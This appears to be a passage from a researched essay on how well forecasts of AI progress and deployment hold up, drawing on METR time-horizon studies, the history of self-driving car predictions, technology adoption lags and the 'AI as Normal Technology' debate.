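METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Developers from the original group now took about 18% less time with AI (plausible range: 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true benefit could be much larger, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time taken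 on each task no longer measures how much they get done. METR is changing the method, which had worked when AI was less useful.

Other studies asked whether the people who maintain a program would accept AI's code. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of it was ready to use. Common faults included missing documentation and too few new tests. In a larger study published in March 2026, four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests. It had adjusted this figure because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that the projects had adopted.

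Neither study let the AI respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor normally would. Missing documentation is easy to add once someone asks for it. The rejected half is therefore a better measure of how much a benchmark score overstates finished work than of what AI could achieve with a reviewer. The later study also used agents from 2024 and 2025, and no comparable review covers the models of late 2026.

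### What a one-week time horizon means

Faisal reports that the time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. It reached about a working week in METR's November results. Measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on METR's old set of tasks. But most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and paying skilled people to spend a week or more on each longer task is expensive.

Errors in those times affect the estimated time horizons more than their growth trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. ErnestScribbler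 could not test whether METR had used stronger programmers for the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

Some doublings of an AI's time horizon represent more progress than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early growth that surprised some forecasters may have required less progress than the same growth would at longer task lengths.

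Kinniment and colleagues also measured work that has no single right answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its own researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, though, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend. The forecasts with the clearest track record are therefore about the work that is easiest to check, and there is hardly any record of forecasts about the judgement that many jobs require.

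Outside software, time horizons may not be a meaningful measure of what models can do. On the Remote Labor Index, models do no worse on projects that took people longer. They can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. A model with a one-week horizon on software tasks may therefore fail at a one-hour task in another job.

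Even in software, ordinary work is harder than the tests. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, estimates how often agents finish the tasks that its own researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the success rates without human help for tasks of two lengths. Fitting METR's kind of curve through each pair of rates gives rough time horizons, shown in the last two rows:

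| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Success on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months. The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, whereas growth on METR's trend would have been nearly fourfold. The implied 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are uncertain because they are based on only two success rates for each month, and none for tasks under two hours, but the October figure matches the 16 minutes that Naam obtained from OpenAI's data. Naam found an 80% horizon of about nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

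The agents seem to have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. If they had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. At OpenAI it was about an eighth, so something other than length must be causing many of the failures. The kind of work matters a good deal, since agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

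Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of the requests were too confused for anyone to complete, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Researchers tend to give better agents harder problems, too, which would hide some of the agents' improvement. The 80% horizon is therefore a poor measure of the agents' capability, but a fair description of how often a researcher can hand over a task without checking on it again.

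### Impressive and useful

In December 2025, Patel wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Seeing Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020 would have made Patel certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. It could not, and Patel concluded that jobs require more than anyone had realised. If that is right, forecasters can underestimate test scores for years without predicting transformative AI too late, and might even predict it too early.

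Large software projects are the strongest evidence against this. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude took 11 days to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recounts how GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in three and a half months. The engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the project would once have taken a team a year or two. Both companies wanted the result for its own sake, so these gains were in usefulness.

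But a rewrite is about as close to a benchmark as real work gets. The old program shows what the new one should do, and programmers can run both and compare them. Most of the necessary context is in the code. Nobody has to persuade a customer or learn over six months what an editor likes. The projects show that AI can do more than small pieces of software work, but they do not test the abilities that Patel thought were missing. They also relied on engineers to supervise the agents. Patel has since come to expect much faster progress, partly because of what AI has achieved in mathematics, another field where results are easy to check.

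OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful for more than rewrites. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs. This spending is good evidence that agents are valuable to people who can describe a task precisely and recognise a bad result, though these researchers work for a company that sells the agents and wants to test them.

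AI is getting better at real work. The best score on freelance projects rose more than sixfold in under a year, and OpenAI's agents finished twice as many of the shorter research tasks in October as in March. But test scores have been rising too, and performance at work seems to be falling further behind them. Naam calculates that the gap between METR-based estimates and real use at OpenAI roughly tripled between June and October.

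The trend in that gap matters more to a forecast of transformative AI than its present size. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the 80% horizon on ordinary research tasks doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's does, it would reach the present test-based figure in about a year and a half. At the pace implied by OpenAI's rates for March and October, it would take about eight years. Those rates are too few to show which pace is right. Even at the faster pace, AI would by then dependably do only tasks of about nine hours, in one company's research department.

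## Self-driving cars, where forecasters expected deployment too soon

Driving is the best-known job that people expected machines to take over much sooner than they did. The expectation grew out of three races run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In March 2004, 15 driverless vehicles attempted a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert, and none got further than about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007, six completed a course through mock city streets with traffic. Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 with engineers from the leading teams. That project became Waymo, which now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States.

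Anyone who extended that trend in 2007 would have expected driverless taxis within a few years. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area, and most Americans still can't hail a driverless taxi.

### What companies promised

Around 2012, companies began giving dates for the deployment of self-driving cars. *Your autonomous vehicle ride might take a while* (Rinehart, 2024) recounts promises by Tesla, General Motors and Ford, and Gizmodo Australia recounts others by Lyft and Baidu.

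| Made in | Company | Promise | By the promised date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Google | Driverless cars on the market by 2018 | Waymo was carrying invited riders around Phoenix |
| 2013 | Tesla | Self-driving cars by 2016 | A demonstration video, which a former engineer testified he had helped to stage |
| 2015 | Baidu | Driverless cars on sale in China by 2020 | None on sale |
| 2016 | Lyft | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars by 2021 | Lyft was selling its self-driving unit |
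| 2016 | Ford | Mass production without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | None in production |
| 2018 | General Motors | Mass production without steering wheels or pedals by 2019 | None in production |
| 2019 | Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in service |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of 20 such predictions that executives had made by 2017. According to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, 18 of them were supposed to come true by the end of 2025, and none had.

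Promises like these are weak evidence about how well people forecast. The executives were raising money and recruiting engineers, and a distant date would have helped with neither. Even enthusiasts did not always believe them. When Tesla's Elon Musk promised a million robotaxis in 2020, Kai-Fu Lee, a large investor in Chinese AI companies, offered to eat them if they appeared, and Brooks offered to join him. Some of the companies lost faith too. Uber sold its self-driving unit in December 2020 and Lyft sold its own in April 2021, according to press reports collected on the blog Pushing Pixels.

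Waymo's plans deserve more weight, because its cars were already driving themselves on public roads. In March 2018, Jaguar Land Rover (2018) announced that it would build up to 20,000 electric cars for Waymo over two years, enough for a million trips a day. Fortune (2018) reported that the cars would join the fleet from 2020, which put the million trips at about 2022. In May 2025, Waymo had 1,500 of these cars. It now provides a little over half a million rides a week, about 7% of the planned number. If rides double every year, Waymo will reach a million a day in late 2030, more than 12 years after the announcement instead of four. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, that would be an error of about +1.1, compared with −1.5 for Hypermind's forecast of MATH.

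### What other forecasters expected

Forecasts from outside the companies varied. *It's 2020. Where are our self-driving cars?* (Piper, 2020) quotes a 2016 Business Insider headline predicting 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. That may have been close if it included cars that steer and brake while a driver watches, but the number with no driver was tiny. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, said in 2013 that truly autonomous cars would take 15 to 20 years to populate American roads. That forecast runs to 2033 and could still prove right.

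On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the community forecast for a December 2015 question, *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), ended at 35%. The community gave 66% on a question from three months later, *Will a Self-Driving Car be available for ride service* (Metaculus, 2016), which had a deadline of the end of 2018. Both resolved no. The community scored −14.8 on the ride-service question, slightly worse than the zero it would have scored by always answering 50%.

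By the early 2020s, Metaculus users had become much more sceptical. In December 2020, Musk said he was extremely confident that Tesla would have complete autonomy the next year. The following May, *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021) asked Metaculus users whether this would happen, and they gave it a 1% chance. They also gave 1% in *will an ordinary person be able to take a self-driving taxi* (Metaculus, 2022), which asked about crossing from Oakland to San Francisco in rush hour on 1 January 2024, and they were right both times.

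Those four probabilities sum to about one expected success, and there were none. If the questions were independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see no successes 22% of the time. Four questions are too few to settle much, but they suggest that forecasters around 2016 were mildly overoptimistic, and far less so than the executives.

Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting contests, held two tournaments on cars with the Wharton School. The Mack Institute's *What We Learned, and What's Next, In Our Vehicle Innovations Forecasting Challenge* reports that three of the four questions about driverless cars in the 2016 contest resolved in favour of fast progress. The fourth asked whether Google would announce public testing before 2017, and Google did so less than four months after that deadline.

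Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, report that forecasters were initially optimistic on six of eight questions about driverless cars, but five of the eight resolved towards slow progress. They first gave a 70% chance that General Motors would test a car in New York City by April 2018, which it did not. At one point they were 90% sure that California would receive fewer than ten reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles in the first half of 2018, but it received 26. On most questions, though, the forecasters corrected their estimates within months as news came in.

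The same tournament included an apparent underprediction. In Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 July 2018, will Waymo launch a driverless transportation service* (2017), the crowd's final forecast was 15%, and the question resolved yes. But the organisers counted rides for invited members of Waymo's Early Rider programme, having ruled three months earlier that the programme as it then stood did not qualify. The Metaculus question about ride services resolved no at the end of 2018. Whether forecasters were too early or too late on Waymo that year depends on which rule one accepts. A driverless service that anyone in the area could use came in 2020, so by that test the sceptics in both crowds were right.

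Sceptics' forecasts could also be too pessimistic. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own account, Waymo had something that looked and felt like one in San Francisco eight years earlier. He does not fully count it, because people still help the cars remotely.

### Why working cars did not become a wide service

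A taxi service needs far greater reliability than a race. If failures come at random, a vehicle that fails once every 190 miles on average has an even chance of finishing a 132-mile desert course. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives a human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, or one every 246,000 miles. To match human drivers, the desert vehicle would have to become about 1,300 times as reliable. The comparison is rough because many failures in the races were breakdowns rather than crashes, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

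The gap looks small in percentages, so the table shows how far a car travels between crashes at different success rates. The last column shows how many miles it must drive without a crash before its makers can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least that high. If the chance of a crash is *p* per mile, the chance of *n* crash-free miles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*.

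| Miles without a crash | Average miles per crash | Clean miles needed as proof |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 300 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 99.9996% (human drivers) | 246,000 | 740,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

Going from constant failure to 99% reliability requires cutting the failure rate by a factor of 100, and going from there to 99.9999% requires cutting it by a further factor of 10,000. If every tenfold cut takes the same time, a team that reached 99% in five years will need ten more to reach 99.9999%.

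Later cuts may well take longer than earlier ones, because engineers meet the common problems first. A problem that comes up every 100 miles will appear on the first day of testing, but a fleet of 100 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, will need more than three months to meet one that comes up every million miles. There may be thousands of problems that rare.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars asked for help at once that answers came late, and waiting cars blocked busy intersections. A support team large enough for scattered problems can't cope when the whole fleet has the same problem at the same time.

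Brooks also had to stand in front of a Waymo on his steep street to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck. A worker was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out into the road, and the Waymo tried three times to get past. A human driver would have seen what was going on and turned round.

Permission to operate was another obstacle. At the start of July 2018, no manufacturer held a permit for driverless testing in California. A single accident could also undo years of work. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, forecasters nearly stopped expecting General Motors' tests in New York to go ahead. In 2023 a car from Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, dragged a person whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service that year and shut it down in December 2024. The blame for a human driver's crash usually stops with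 that driver, but a company that runs driverless cars is answerable for all of them, and a fault in one car's software is probably in the others too.

Each new city also adds costs. Before Waymo opens a service, it maps the streets in detail and has people drive its cars around them. Afterwards it needs depots, chargers, cleaners and support staff. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes three groups of people who keep the cars going: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead signal or turn left instead of right, and gig workers who are paid about $20 a visit to close doors left open. The companies do not publish how often their cars need remote help, but Brooks says observers believe it is every few miles. The business case for driverless taxis depends on saving drivers' wages, and paying for all this help reduces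 the saving.

Expansion has therefore been slow and expensive. Waymo raised $5.6 billion to enter new cities in 2025, about 16 times its annual revenue at the end of that year. It entered two that year, Austin and Atlanta. In August 2025, it had an estimated 800 cars in San Francisco and 36 in Atlanta.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

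Independent figures also show Waymo's cars crashing less often than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million, 68% below the human rate. This figure is not limited to injury crashes, so it does not contradict Waymo's 82%. The reduction also varied between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. A forecast based on Phoenix would have overestimated the reduction in San Francisco.

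Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and the cars keep changing, so miles driven in the past are limited evidence about the present system. There are also too few miles to compare the worst accidents. Americans have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo analysed.

Waymo has had trouble on freeways. It began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, and eventually offered them in five of its 13 US operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It stopped in May 2026 after several cars drove into stretches closed for construction. During a six-week recall, Waymo updated its software to handle such closures better (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps,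 Recall*). The cars started returning to freeways in late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

On 5 November, three Waymos entered another closed construction zone, on Route 101 south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city. The pause was still in place two weeks later, when Kenney (2026) wrote *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Rides on ordinary streets continue.

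Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in these incidents. California still acted against the service, despite its excellent average safety, because of one kind of mistake that Waymo had tried to fix and that had come back within four months. An average benchmark score would not have revealed this problem.

### Errors about capability and errors about deployment

Forecasting when self-driving cars will arrive requires guessing both when a car will be able to drive alone and how fast companies will then deploy it. Tesla was wrong about when its cars could drive alone. In late 2025, six years after Musk promised a million robotaxis, its taxi service in Austin still had an employee in the front passenger seat. Waymo was much closer on capability, opening its driverless service to the public about two years after Google's original date. Most of its delay came after that opening, and five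 years later, at the end of 2025, it was in only five cities.

The two errors are hard to separate completely. A car that can drive in Phoenix but not in heavy snow has only part of the capability people had in mind, so some of the slow expansion was due to unfinished engineering. None of the five cities where Waymo was operating at the end of 2025 gets much snow.

Electric cars are a clearer case because they are known to work. Of the nine questions about them in Good Judgment's second tournament, the one on battery costs resolved towards fast progress, and the other eight, on sales, chargers and manufacturers' plans, resolved towards slow progress. Brooks had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and enthusiasts called him a pessimist. The electric share of sales in 2025 was under 8.5%. So forecasters can be right about a technology and still overestimate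 its sales, as participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did with hydrogen.

### How much the case says about AI in general

Self-driving cars bear most directly on the fourth premise, that no other part of a forecast of transformative AI is wrong in the opposite direction by as much as the benchmark forecasts were. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to be capable of nearly all work in 20 years and to transform the economy 10 years after that. If the capability takes half as long as expected but deployment takes three times as long, the transformation comes in 40 years, not 30. If deployment takes only twice as long, the errors cancel. A deployment error as large as the one in Waymo's 2018 plan could therefore outweigh a large error in the capability forecast.

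Whether to expect such an error elsewhere depends on why self-driving cars took so long to deploy. Part of the reason was physical. *Autonomous Vehicles 2023, Part I* (Brooks, 2023) blames technology enthusiasts who were used to deploying software on a large scale and forgot that cars are physical objects that drive on roads. But much of the AI that people now forecast is software. A company can give every customer a new model on the same day, without building a vehicle or mapping a street, and generative AI has spread far faster than robotaxis. Brooks's explanation is therefore a reason not to expect the same delay with office work.

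Errors also usually do less harm in an office than on the road. A bad turn can kill someone in a second, while an accountant usually has time to find a bad figure before the accounts go out. The time it takes to check work matters as much as the danger. Suppose a report takes a person an hour to write and ten minutes to check, and whenever the AI's version is wrong the person writes it from scratch. An AI that is right 80% of the time cuts the average from 60 minutes to 22. One that is right 99% of the time cuts it to just under 11, and raising that to 99.9999% saves only about another half-minute. Watching a car drive itself, by contrast, takes as long as driving it. A taxi company saves no wages until the car needs no watching, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the last gains in reliability.

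This difference considerably weakens the analogy with driving, but only while people check the AI's work. If someone spends ten minutes checking each report that used to take an hour, output per person can rise at most sixfold. Larger gains would require trusting unchecked work, so the AI would need some of the reliability that a driverless taxi needs. A sixfold gain across most desk work would still be a huge change. The driving record is therefore a better guide to when AI can run an organisation alone than to when it can make the people there far more productive.

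Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training them. Reading scans doesn't require a fleet of vehicles, so physical deployment can't fully explain why AI arrives later than forecast. Radiologists also do more than read scans: they talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for a diagnosis. But radiology and driving are both regulated, and mistakes in either can kill, so neither is much evidence about work where mistakes do little harm and nobody needs a licence.

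People also choose these examples because the predictions failed publicly. Like the three misses on MATH, the 18 missed dates on Brooks's list are not separate pieces of evidence, since every company was stuck on much the same problem at the same time. Driving, radiology and perhaps electric cars provide two or three cases of slow deployment, all in fields where safety or physical equipment matters. These cases justify putting a real probability on a long lag, but they are too few to show how long the lag would be at an accounting firm.

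Self-driving cars are an even worse guide to how fast AI's abilities will grow. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes Brooks, whose scepticism about cars had held up well, warning in January 2024 that another AI winter, a collapse in interest and funding, might be "just around the corner". Less than three years later, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

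## Whether slow deployment only postpones the effect

Driverless cars worked in Phoenix years before most Americans could ride in one. People who expect transformative AI early reply that if capable AI comes ten years sooner than forecast, and employers take as long as usual to deploy it, the economy will also change ten years sooner. This follows only if the lag starts when the capability arrives and lasts a fixed time.

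### Four models of the lag

Take a forecaster who expects AI able to do nearly all work in 2045. The forecaster allows 15 years for deployment, which puts economic transformation in 2060. The capability then arrives in 2035. The date of transformation is the later of

*C* + *L* and *R*,

where *C* is the year the capability arrives, *L* is the number of years deployment takes, and *R* is the year in which the last outside requirement falls into place. The result depends on what happens to *L* and *R*.

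| What holds deployment back | Transformation | Years gained | Proportional error carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed lag of 15 years | 2050 | 10 | 0.49 |
| A lag that capable AI cuts to 8 years | 2043 | 17 | 0.96 |
| Another requirement, such as power supply or a change in the law, that stays unmet until 2055 | 2055 | 5 | 0.22 |
| A permanent obstacle | Never | None | None |

The last column assumes the forecast was made in 2025 and, like the transfer coefficient, compares waiting times. The wait for the capability fell from 20 years to 10, and under a fixed lag the wait for transformation fell from 35 years to 25. On a logarithmic scale, the second fall is about half the size of the first. So even when transformation also arrives a full ten years earlier, only about half of the proportional error carries over. The coefficient for a benchmark miss would usually be even lower, because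 some of the error doesn't carry over from the benchmark to the capability.

The 17 years in the second row overstate the effect of the early capability. AI that arrived on schedule in 2045 would presumably also have cut the lag to 8 years, bringing transformation in 2053. Ten of the 17 years therefore come from the early capability, and the other seven come from correcting an overestimate of the lag. A benchmark miss is evidence for the ten-year shift, but we would need evidence about deployment to support the other seven years.

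In the third row, the lag grows from 15 years to 20 because the capability arrives early but the power stations or laws do not. The gain could be smaller than five years. If the law changes in 2055 and employers then need five years of work that they couldn't start sooner, transformation comes in 2060 whether the capability arrives in 2035 or 2045. If the obstacle is permanent, the forecast of 2060 was too early, no matter how pessimistic the forecaster was about AI's abilities.

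### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made factory electrification the standard example of a long lag. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces the lag through total factor productivity, which is output relative to the capital and labour used. In American manufacturing, this grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. In that decade, electricity's share of the power used in factories rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%. The surge in productivity reached 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, so a few exceptional firms can't explain it.

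Factory owners had good reasons to wait. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from long overhead shafts and belts, and many owners put an electric motor at the end of a shaft that turned a whole group of machines, which saved little. Giving each machine its own motor saved much more, because it let engineers build light, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But scrapping a serviceable factory to get those savings seldom paid. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) also found that the fuel savings mattered less than the extra output from the same capital and labour.

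Several other things changed just before the surge, so the delay may not have been a fixed lag set by the time old factories took to wear out. After about 1914, the price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially, partly because political changes had freed those utilities from regulation by town governments. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before, which made labour-saving layouts more attractive. Investment in new plant was also unusually strong in the 1920s.

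If engineers had perfected the electric motor ten years earlier, immigration would still have ended when it did. Cheap power might have come somewhat sooner, because better motors would have given utilities more customers. The episode therefore looks like a mixture of the fixed lag and the late requirement, and an earlier motor would probably have brought the surge forward by less than ten years.

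Over the decade, productivity rose 76% in manufacturing, 14% in farming, and about 22%, or 2% a year, across the whole private economy. Even after the long wait, electrification produced growth far below the 30% a year that some economic definitions of transformative AI require.

### Adoption lags across countries

One technology in one country is a small sample. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries, using data from 1820 to 2003. Records of when a country first used a technology are often missing, so they inferred the date from the shape of its later growth. Use tends to grow fast at first and more slowly later, so a country where growth is slowing more sharply than in another probably started more recently.

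The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. The version published two years later, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), gives an average of 45. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Comin and Hobijn kept only 836 of 1,278 estimates. They dropped most of the others because those estimates put adoption more than ten years before the technology's invention. This rule removes only estimates that are too early, so the true average lag may be somewhat shorter.

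Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The average was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Some newer technologies still spread slowly. Solar power, which they date from 1954, took 56 years, and electric cars, dated from 1973, took 37.

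These figures are a poor substitute for the 15 years in the example. They measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how long it then takes to change that country's economy. Electricity had reached American factories well before it raised their productivity. The 4G figure makes adoption look especially fast, because it counts everyone a network covers, whether or not they use it. On the other hand, the averages include many poor countries, and the United States and Britain adopted new technologies much faster than the rest of the world.

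Comin and Hobijn found that when a technology was invented ten years later, the lag between its invention and its arrival in a country was 4.3 years shorter. This trend follows the date of invention rather than how capable the technology is, so it doesn't show that capable AI would speed up its own deployment, as the second model assumes. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers can't have started it. Later technologies may have arrived sooner because transport was better, customers were richer and workers were more educated.

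If later inventions have shorter lags, a technology that arrives early will take longer to have its effect. On Comin and Hobijn's trend, a technology that would have had a 15-year lag if invented in 2045 would have a lag of about 19 years if invented in 2035. Transformation would then come in 2054 instead of 2060, so inventing the technology ten years earlier would bring transformation forward by only six. Fink and colleagues estimate that lags shrink by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, which gives a lag of just under 17 years and transformation in 2052. The 2052 estimate is probably better, because Comin and Hobijn note that their trend cannot continue forever.

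### The productivity J-curve

Some of the historical lag may come from mismeasurement. New general-purpose technologies need other investments, such as redesigning processes and retraining staff, which national accounts mostly omit. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this omission distorts productivity figures.

A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Official productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers are making something of value. Once the new process is ready, all 100 workers return to production and output rises to 130. The whole gain is recorded as greater efficiency, although some of it is a return on the earlier investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

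Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the model to computer hardware and software in the United States and found that by the end of 2017 total factor productivity was 15.9% higher than official measures implied. That is a large correction for economists, but even if the entire gap had built up in 20 years, official figures would have understated annual growth by only about 0.7 percentage points. An error of that size could hide the first signs of a transformation, but not growth of 30% a year.

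The J-curve mainly supports the idea that slow deployment only postpones the effect, because it gives a reason to expect flat or falling productivity before a gain. But productivity would also fall if firms wasted money on AI, so a dip can't prove that a gain will follow.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known case for a long lag. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and they call it "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal technologies.

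Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. *Invention* is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider spread of its use through society, sometimes after changes to organisations, norms and laws. Each stage has its own speed limits. Benchmarks measure the first stage, so a surprising benchmark result is weak evidence about the speed of the other three.

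One of these limits is safety. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis. Hospitals that know of such failures test new tools slowly. Another limit is unwritten knowledge, which AI products may have to learn industry by industry or even firm by firm. The last is reorganisation, for which Narayanan and Kapoor cite David. They write that electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

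"AI as Normal Technology" says that its argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. The newsletter of the same name later told readers that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 should not make them find the thesis more convincing, and that a future breakthrough should not make them find it less so. On this view, a wrong benchmark forecast should barely change a forecast of economic transformation.

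A long lag isn't enough to support that conclusion. If deployment takes 40 years from the day the capability arrives, a capability that comes ten years early still brings the transformation ten years forward. Capability can matter as little as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest only if institutions change on their own timetable, as in the third model. Some of their statements fit that model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit society's transformation more than progress in capabilities does. But the 2025 essay describes a loop in which people use early products and developers learn from that use to make better ones. That loop can't start before the products exist, so an earlier capability would start it earlier.

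Narayanan and Kapoor have since conceded in the newsletter that their framework is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building better AI systems. Narayanan (2026), in the machine-learning conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as an example. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

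Kapoor and Narayanan also limit the argument to benefits and jobs. In May 2026, they pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can do harm with AI without waiting for an organisation to adopt it. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect slow economic growth, but not a slow rise in misuse.

### AI that helps with its own adoption

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks AI will spread much faster than electricity did. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the slow cases come from an older kind of AI. To use a sepsis tool, a hospital had to buy it, connect it to its records and train its staff. A doctor can now ask a chatbot on a phone whether a treatment plan has any obvious faults, without the hospital having to adopt anything. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

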